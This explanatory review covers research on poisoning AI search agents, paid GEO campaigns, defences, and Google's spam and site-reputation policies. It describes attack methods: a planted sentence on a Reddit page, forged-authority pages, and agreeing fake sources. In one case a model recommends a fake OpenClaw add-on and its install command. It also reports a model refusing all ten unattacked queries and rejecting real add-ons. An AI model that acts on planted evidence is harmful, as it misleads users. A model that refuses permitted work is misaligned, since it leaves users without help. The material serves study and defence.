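Researchers gave three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a subscription, dating apps and local restaurants. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where users write the content, mostly Reddit. On at least ten of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved the same user-written page for more than one question.

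For each topic, Zhang and colleagues took the user-written page that an agent retrieved most often and added about 13 words recommending an invented product or business. Their software changed the search result on its way to the agent and left the live page unaltered. In one run, adding a sentence praising a nonexistent Austin restaurant to the retrieved copy of a Reddit thread led Co-STORM to describe the restaurant as "highly recommended" and cite the thread.

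| Agent | Retrieved the planted text | Named the invention, if retrieved | Named the invention, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The paper's headline range of 38% to 51% comes from the middle column. The last column is a better guide to what an attacker would achieve, and its figures are still high for an attack that uses one sentence on one page.

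The attack's success varied widely by subject. When the agents retrieved the text, they named an invented roadside assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. Two topics on dietary supplements produced almost no attacks because the agents rarely found the same user-written page twice. After moderators of a supplements forum said people were already trying to manipulate AI answers through it, the researchers ran 460 more questions from such forums. Co-STORM named a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports. The researchers counted any appearance of the name, so a report that expressed doubt about it would still count as a success.

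Some of the conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers chose their target pages by watching the agents' searches, which an outsider usually can't do. They also put the planted sentence into the short extract that accompanies a search result, although on the real web the search engine chooses that extract. In a harder test, they added about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads, up to three per topic, and the agents named the invention in 18% to 31% of all runs. Neither test accounted for moderators deleting the text. All three agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

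Zhang and colleagues didn't attack commercial agents, because that would have required publishing false claims on the live web, but they did count the sources those agents cite. User-written pages made up 12.1% of citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% (three of 748) in OpenAI's Deep Research, so the two products may differ a lot in their exposure to false claims planted on such pages.

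Filtering by perplexity made matters worse because the planted sentences were slightly more fluent than ordinary forum comments, so a filter for odd-looking text would have removed honest comments first. Blocking all user-written sites stopped the attack, and the average quality score of Co-STORM's reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers argue that this score does not capture the value of first-hand experience, which is plausible for questions such as how to cancel a subscription.

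### False evidence works better than orders

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) counted an attack as successful only if the answer recommended the attacker's invented brand, which does more harm than mentioning it. The researchers wrote 44 requests, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology, and gave them to 13 language models with a search tool. They replaced either the first or the first three of ten search results with pages promoting the brand.

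They compared six kinds of attack:

| What the attacker planted | Success, average of 13 models | Success, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the model | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden "facts" about the brand | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A search extract that differs from the page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page with forged authority | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three seemingly independent pages that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
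| A forged authority, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 65.9% |

Hidden instructions, the method used in 2024, had almost stopped working on these models. Chen and colleagues explain that a well-trained model can recognise a command in a web page and not follow it. A false study or fake review contains no command, so the model treats it as evidence and reaches the conclusion the attacker intended.

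Adding distinct sources made the attack much stronger. On Gemini 3 Flash, one page from the group of agreeing sources succeeded 39% of the time, two succeeded 55% and three 77%. Repeating one authoritative-looking page two or three times made little difference, and neither did moving the three agreeing pages down the list of results. The latter result may not contradict Puerto and colleagues' finding about position, because they measured which source the answer cited first, whereas here the answer only had to recommend the brand. With about 44 requests per test, Chen and colleagues could also have missed a moderate effect.

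The choice of model mattered more than the kind of attack. Across all six kinds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the invented brand, GPT-5.4 mini did so in 0.8% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 31.4%. When attacks using the chain of citations failed to get the brand recommended, 15% of the answers still moved noticeably towards the attacker's claim.

Chen and colleagues then gave three of the more vulnerable models a prompt telling them to examine sources, cross-check claims and distrust instructions in web pages. The attacks' success rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% on DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax M2.7. Cross-checking offers limited protection when the attacker has written several of the sources.

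A smaller experiment shows why low attack success rates can mislead. Models were asked to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source framework for AI agents. When the search results included three false pages, GPT-5.4 mini recommended a made-up add-on in all ten cases and gave the command to install it, although it had resisted nearly every attack in the main test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time, but it also gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases without an attack. In eight of those, it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons, which are real.

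These rates assume that the attacker already has pages in the top results. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the original attack pages, judged the answers and was also one of the models tested. To check for bias, the researchers had another model rewrite some of the attack pages, which changed at most one of 308 outcomes for GPT-5.4 mini.

### What gets through on the live web

Old-fashioned spam has trouble getting into the results. *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (2026) found that 98.2% of traditional attacks on AI search failed at retrieval, as cited in *Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026). Text aimed at the answer-writing model still got through. Search companies have spent decades learning to detect stuffed keywords and link farms, but those signals are absent from a fluent article on a reputable platform.

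In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by how well they ate hot dogs, with himself in first place. He had made it all up, but within a day ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating it. The test shows that these systems could repeat a false claim as fact on the basis of one unsupported page. His page had no competition because nobody else had written about the subject, so the test doesn't show that a similar page could change an answer about mortgages or medicines. It was also a single demonstration, so it gives no success rate.

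Paid campaigns do compete to influence answers to ordinary questions. For *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a Chinese GEO vendor, then used the accounts that published them to find other accounts promoting the same clients. They identified 3,755 accounts on three platforms and analysed 1,985 of them, which had published about 466,000 likely paid articles. Most of these articles promoted ordinary goods and services, and a growing share were ranked lists with the client at the top.

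The researchers then asked nine AI assistants questions that these articles seemed designed to answer. Between 4.5% and 20% of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve came from the network. The lower figure covers only pages by accounts they had identified, while the higher one covers any page that names the client, including some honest coverage. In a separate test on eight assistants, 52% of answers named the network's client and 68% named a leading brand in the same category.

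Tang and colleagues chose questions that the network had targeted, so these shares don't describe AI search as a whole. An assistant might also name a client for other reasons. The network's influence is clearer in the case of Baidu's assistant, which ranked road bike makers as "one king and four queens", a phrase from the network's campaign. Of the 98 references behind its answers, 51 had the brand or the phrase in their titles.

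### Two defences and their cost to honest pages

Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, proposed a defence called GEO Defender that works at two steps of the chain. First it retrains the ranker that selects pages. For each page d, let

r(d) = log [(new ranker's probability for d) / (old ranker's probability for d)].

If the old ranker gave a page a 20% share of the probability and the new one gives it 10%, r is log(0.10/0.20), or about −0.69. Training makes r higher for an original page and for another relevant page than for a version of the original rewritten by a GEO method. A further term keeps r similar for the two unaltered pages, so that the defence doesn't promote one at the other's expense.

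For the second step, a language model compares answers that relied on the rewritten page with answers that avoided it, and writes guidelines for using sources. The system adds these to the prompt of the model that writes the answer, which needs no retraining. Li and colleagues built the whole defence from only 36 examples and tested it on 616 others. Each test case contained nine unaltered pages and one rewritten page, and an attack succeeded if the answer used the rewritten page as a source. These are the results for GPT-5.5:

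| Defence | Attack success | Use of unaltered pages, relative to a search without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 89.7% |
| Fixed warning in the prompt | 36.4% | 71.7% |
| New ranker only | 10.1% | 98.8% |
| Guidelines only | 10.4% | 78.0% |
| Both | 5.0% | 86.7% |

On average across five models, the full defence cut attack success from 50.3% to 6.2%, while the use of unaltered pages rose from 87.8% to 94.1%. It also worked against four GEO methods that were not in its training examples. The 50.3% figure overstates the effect of rewriting, because an answer might have used the same page in its original form.

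A larger problem is that the "attack" pages contained no added falsehoods. Li and colleagues acknowledge that optimisation and manipulation differ in intent, which a ranker can't detect. An honest publisher who adds statistics or quotations, as Aggarwal and colleagues recommend, would produce the kind of page that GEO Defender learns to demote. The experiment doesn't measure this harm to honest publishers, because it counts every optimised page as an attack. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) had already described the difficulty. A shop that claims to sell "the best and cheapest smartphones" may win a recommendation by matching the user's query, and search engine operators normally consider such matching good practice.

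Zheng and colleagues built their benchmark to separate better presentation from false claims. They took 247 queries from Aggarwal and colleagues' collection and rewrote one page for each in two versions. One improved the presentation and kept the facts, while the other used similar techniques to insert a false claim. Without a defence, the false claim succeeded 55.7% of the time on average across three open models, counting a hedged or contradicted claim as half a success.

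Two existing safety filters, Granite Guardian and Llama Guard 3, barely helped. They reduced the success rate only to 54.0% and 52.5%, respectively, because they look for harmful content and a fluent false claim breaks none of their rules. On one model, Granite Guardian made more answers worse than better, perhaps by removing honest passages that contradicted the claim. A third tool, which has the model check its own answer against the sources, cut the success rate on Llama 4 to 0.4%, but it did this by rejecting almost every answer, including 98.4% of those written from unaltered pages.

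Zheng and colleagues then trained a small detector on examples of both kinds of rewriting. It computes an embedding of each passage and blocks the passage if that embedding is too close to the average for any of eight types of false-claim rewriting. This cut the success rate from 55.7% to 29.2%. The detector wrongly blocked 2.2% of passages when the page had been honestly optimised and 2.3% when it was unaltered. With about 11 passages per question, that is roughly one wrongly blocked passage for every four questions. The answers were about as accurate as before.

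The detector reduced the attacks' success by 48% when the test pages came from the same process as its training text, but by 32% when the attack pages were written from an independent set of instructions. Zheng and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knows about the detector and rewrites a page until it passes, as Lowd and Meek's spammers did by adding good words.

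## Where search engines draw the line between optimisation and spam (2021–2026)

Zheng and colleagues knew which of their test pages were attacks because they had created the false claims themselves. A search engine doesn't have this information, so it needs rules about what counts as spam.

### Google's definition

Google now defines spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its systems "into featuring content prominently". An earlier version of the policy described spam as web content designed to deceive users or manipulate its systems "in order to rank highly". The change matters because an AI-written answer can feature a page without ranking it. The new definition also includes attempts to manipulate AI answers as an example of spam.

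On 15 May 2026, Google announced a change to its spam policies. Google's *Latest documentation updates*, a log of changes to its advice for site owners, explains that the change was meant to clarify that the policies cover all of Google Search. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, notes that the change added no new rules but explicitly extended the existing ones to AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its search results, and to AI Mode, a more extensive form of AI search. In February, Google and Bing had already warned informally that keeping separate versions of pages for AI crawlers counts as cloaking.

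Under this definition, manipulation is enough to make something spam, even if it deceives no reader. Readers also matter in some of the specific rules. For example, Google prohibits "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, typically with "little to no value to users". Google may also act against spam that isn't on its list of prohibited practices.

On the same day, Google published a guide to optimising pages for AI answers. It says that ordinary SEO still applies because the AI features rely on pages that Google's normal ranking systems retrieve. It also says that site owners don't need to rewrite pages for AI, which fits Puerto and colleagues' finding that such rewriting brought little benefit. Creating a separate page for every variation of a question counts as scaled content abuse if the main aim is to manipulate rankings or AI answers.

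The guide also discourages "inauthentic mentions" of a product on other sites, but says only that seeking them "isn't as helpful as it might seem". PPC Land lists these mentions among the practices that the spam policies prohibit, although the phrase comes from the guide. Fake recommendations could still violate the policies' general definition of spam. They can also influence a model that reads them, as Chen, Ren and colleagues found when several pages agreed. Google's advice therefore depends on its ranking and spam systems stopping such pages before a model reads them.

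### The research attacks under Google's rules

Many attacks in the research literature resemble practices that Google already prohibits:

| Classic technique | What Google prohibits | Similar research attack | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword stuffing | Filling a page with keywords to manipulate rankings | Inserting query terms | One or two insertions may look natural |
| Automated synonym rewriting | Republishing slightly altered copies | Word substitution | The attacker may be editing an original page |
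| Hidden text | Placing content where visitors can't easily see it, solely to manipulate search engines | Invisible characters | They disguise a visible word instead of adding hidden ones |
| Automated rank checking | Sending automated queries without permission | Black-box probing | Probing uses the results to plan an attack |
| Forum and comment spam | Adding spam through channels meant for users' content | Planting a recommendation in a discussion thread | A single fluent sentence may look like an honest comment |
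| Buying links | Paying for links that pass ranking credit | None in attacks on text alone | |

Google's policy mentions synonyms twice, both times in rules about copied material. One rule covers pages generated from scraped content through "automated transformations like synonymizing, translating, or other obfuscation techniques". The other covers copying a page and modifying it slightly, for example "by substituting synonyms". Such changes can make copied text look new. PRADA, the word substitution attack, is instead meant to raise the score of a page that may be entirely original. Using it on one's own original page would break neither rule, but would still meet the general definition of spam, because the program chooses words for their effect on the ranker.

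Invisible characters also don't fit the rules neatly. Google's examples of hidden text include white words on a white background and text set at font size zero, both of which add words that visitors can't see. Boucher and colleagues instead put invisible characters inside visible words. Some of their attacks aimed to keep a document out of the results, which is hard to describe as manipulating a search engine into featuring it.

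The rule on automated queries is stricter. It prohibits "scraping results for rank-checking purposes" without express permission. Google's stated reason is that automated traffic uses resources and interferes with its service. An attacker who repeatedly tested a page against Google would break the rule even if the page never changed position, and so would an SEO company that scraped results to check how its clients' honest pages ranked. The rule makes black-box attacks harder to carry out within Google's policies, but it doesn't help decide whether a particular page is spam.

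Link buying has no equivalent in these attacks because the rankers in the experiments process only text. Google counts money, free products and free services as payment for links. But it allows paid links if the page's code marks them as "nofollow" or "sponsored", so a page that breaks the rules can look identical to a reader to one that follows them.

### Three possible tests

Google's rules on link spam and scaled content both depend on whether the main purpose was to manipulate rankings. But most people who do SEO want their pages to rank higher, so a test based on motive alone could misclassify useful pages as spam. For example, a plumber might publish a clear guide to fixing a dripping tap only because many people search for one, yet the guide gives searchers exactly what they want. The same test could also clear a keyword-stuffed page because its owner didn't understand the rules. Ray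 (2026), a search consultant, says in *Prediction* that some companies don't know that their own tactics, or those of their SEO agencies, violate Google's guidelines.

A test based on the reader's benefit would accept the plumber's guide even if the plumber had bought 500 links to it. Those links might push it above an equally good guide whose author had bought none, and Google's link rule makes no exception for useful pages. The test would also class as spam a dull page that helps nobody but doesn't try to manipulate anything. Such a page may deserve a low rank, but calling it spam would make the word mean little more than "bad".

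The definition of a ranking attack suggests a third test: whether a page ranks higher than its relevance deserves. This test describes the harm to competing authors well, but it requires an independent measure of relevance, because the search engine's own score may be wrong. A page can also rank too high because of an error its author didn't cause. And a false page can be the most relevant one for a question, as Thomas Germain's hot dog ranking probably was, and still mislead readers.

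A page's text alone can't settle these cases. They also depend on whether the search engine's crawler received the same page as visitors, whether someone paid for the links, and how many similar pages the site has published. Search engines can't get some of this information. Kevin Indig writes in his search newsletter, Growth Memo, that companies sometimes pay for places in supposedly objective "best of" lists, and that Google can't detect this because the deals are private. A better text classifier wouldn't help, because an honest reviewer could have written the same list.

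### How Google enforces the rules

Google uses both automated detection and human review to find spam. Its main automated system is SpamBrain, which Google describes as AI-based and which runs all the time. Google calls a notable improvement to its spam detection a "spam update". A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results.

A site that corrects the problem may recover once the automated systems learn, over several months, that it now complies. But when Google removes the effect of spammy links, the site can't regain the advantage they gave it by correcting the violation.

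Human reviewers can impose a penalty called a manual action. According to Google's documentation log, Google may also use spam reports from the public as grounds for a manual action since April 2026. Site owners can ask Google to reconsider. If a site keeps breaking the rules, for instance by moving the same material to a new subdomain, Google may remove more of the site from its results.

Google released five spam updates in 2026, compared with one in 2025. Ray counted four by early October, in March, June, August and September. The March update took a record 19.5 hours to roll out, and PPC Land reports that Google never said what kind of spam it targeted. The August update began on the 18th (Schwartz, 2026, *Google August 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out*). The September update began on the 24th (Schwartz, 2026, *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out*) and finished in October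 (Schwartz, 2026, *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report*). The fifth began on 8 December and finished about 29 hours later, based on the times in Schwartz (2026), *Google December 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out*.

In October, Ray wrote that the time between updates kept shrinking. The August and September updates were 37 days apart, but the next update came 75 days later. The number of updates is also a poor measure of how much spam Google removed. Schwartz warned that updates aimed at spam can cause "collateral damage", and none of these announcements gave a false positive rate.

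Google also changed its guidance on quality at the start of October. According to Ray, it now describes fake authors as a form of deception and mentions invented names and false credentials. Ray adds that it now gives mass-produced AI content without oversight as an example of little or no effort.

### Brands that rank themselves first

Companies often publish lists of the best products in their category and rank their own first. Google's policies don't specifically ban this. A reader can usually see that the company wrote the list, but an AI answer might repeat the recommendation without making clear that the company was promoting its own product.

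*Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, October 2026) covers Ray's latest measurement of these lists, based on 100 queries about business software. Citations of the lists in AI Overviews had fallen by 38%. Of the answers that still cited one, 83% did not recommend its publisher.

Ray had explained her method in June, in *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*. She chose one question for each of 100 kinds of business software and used Anthropic's Claude to collect Google's answers and their sources from a database run by Ahrefs, an SEO tools company. She compared the answers from 15 April, 15 May and 8 June. A brand counted as cited if its own list was among the sources, and as recommended if the answer named it as a choice. Eighty of the questions produced an AI Overview. The answers cited 323 self-promotional lists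 and left out the publisher in 224 cases (69%).

For example, Google's answer for "best help desk software" cited a list in which Pylon ranked itself first. The answer didn't recommend Pylon, but recommended Zendesk, Freshdesk and Help Scout, three competitors that Pylon had included in its list.

Ray believes that Google has changed how it treats these lists, though she acknowledges that outsiders can't easily check this. At least part of the result has a simpler explanation. Suppose five small companies each publish a list with themselves first, followed by the same three market leaders. Each small company gets one mention and each leader gets five. A language model whose recommendations depend on agreement among sources would recommend the leaders, even without a rule against self-promotion. In Ray's own comparison, the recommended brands generally had more links and mentions elsewhere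 on the web, which supports this explanation. The rise from 69% to 83% is better evidence of a change than either figure alone, although a growing number of competing lists could also have contributed.

Ray's June study didn't measure how often Google recommended the same brands when it didn't cite their lists, so the high percentages don't show that the lists fail to help. A study by the company Scrunch, covering 10,000 web addresses cited by AI systems, compared answers that cited a vendor's own list with those that didn't. *Self-ranked brands gain AI recommendations from 4% to 7%, Scrunch finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that brand mentions reached 39% when an answer cited the list, compared with 19% otherwise, and that recommendations rose from 4% to 7%. A brand can therefore be absent from most answers that cite its list and still appear more often than it otherwise would. The list may not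 be the cause, however, because AI systems could be more likely to cite a company's list when the company is already relevant to the question.

The evidence from ordinary search results is also mixed. Ray found that dozens of sites with these lists began to lose search traffic around 20 January 2026, and that the losses often spread beyond the section containing the lists. Many of the more than 40 sites she analysed had also mass-produced AI-written pages, and some had hundreds or thousands of self-promotional lists, so their losses are weak evidence of what would happen to a company with one. Rijo (2026), in *Vendor listicles gain 38% median traffic since Google's January demotion*, uses data from Indig to report that traffic to vendors' lists had risen by a median of 38% by August. Google could have demoted the heaviest users of the tactic while leaving most lists alone.

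Ray has a commercial interest in the subject. As Rijo notes, Ray works with companies that have lost traffic after Google's updates, and consultancies in her field sell help to such companies.

### Borrowed reputation and the European exception

Google generally assumes that a new page is about as good as the other pages on the same site. This gives outside companies a reason to publish on reputable sites. A casino advertisement on a respected medical site, for instance, could rank above a specialist gambling site.

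In March 2024, Google introduced a policy against publishing third-party material on a site mainly because the site already ranks well, and it began to enforce the policy with manual actions in May. Google says it would be unlikely to act against a news site that hires a freelancer to interview chefs and publishes the interviews under its own editorial control, even if they include affiliate links, which earn the site a commission. It would be likely to act against a business publication that copies an unsigned article selling cannabis oil from a marketplace and publishes it where readers can't reach it from the site's menus.

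Reviewers judge how much control the host exercises over a page by considering whether its design and quality match the rest of the site, who takes responsibility for the content, and whether the same text appears elsewhere. No single factor is necessary or sufficient, and the page's wording provides only part of the evidence.

In January 2025, Google appeared to begin issuing many of these manual actions to European sites, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To Europe* (2025). Publishers complained that the policy hurt their rankings and reduced their advertising income, medianet reported in *Google ändert Spam-Richtlinien nach Druck der EU-Kommission* (2026). In November 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits the power of large technology companies and allows fines of up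 to 10% of worldwide annual turnover.

Through its monitoring, the Commission had found that Google demoted news sites and other publishers when they carried material from commercial partners, Euronext reports. The EU considered carrying such material a common and legitimate way for publishers to earn money. By May 2026, Google had offered to change how it applied its site reputation abuse policy to news sites, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Adjust Its Site Reputation Abuse Policy For EU News Sites* (2026).

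Google announced the new rules on 28 August, and they took effect two days later. They cover searches by people in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the 27 EU countries plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. The rules apply according to the searcher's location, so Google can demote a page for searchers in New York without demoting it for searchers in Paris.

In the EEA, Google no longer uses manual actions under this policy. Instead, it may classify the third-party section as separate from the main site, and its systems then gradually learn to rank the two independently. PPC Land (2026) describes this as cutting the section off from the host's ranking signals, although Google says the section doesn't lose them immediately.

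Suppose, to simplify, that the casino page would score 0.40 on its own, but the medical site's reputation adds 0.30. Its total of 0.70 puts it above a specialist gambling site that scores 0.60. The European approach tries to take away this undeserved advantage, without adding a penalty, by separating the page from its host. If Google does this, the page's score eventually falls towards 0.40 and the gambling site ranks higher. A manual action, by contrast, could push the page below 0.40 or remove it altogether.

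Google has also lifted its earlier manual actions under the policy for searches in the EEA. Affected sites can ask for reconsideration, and eligible ones can then go to mediation. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, welcomed what he called the "repeal" of a policy that had "unfairly penalised publishers". Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) calls the change an adjustment to enforcement and says the company still worries that applying the DMA too broadly could stop it from dealing with real threats to its search results.
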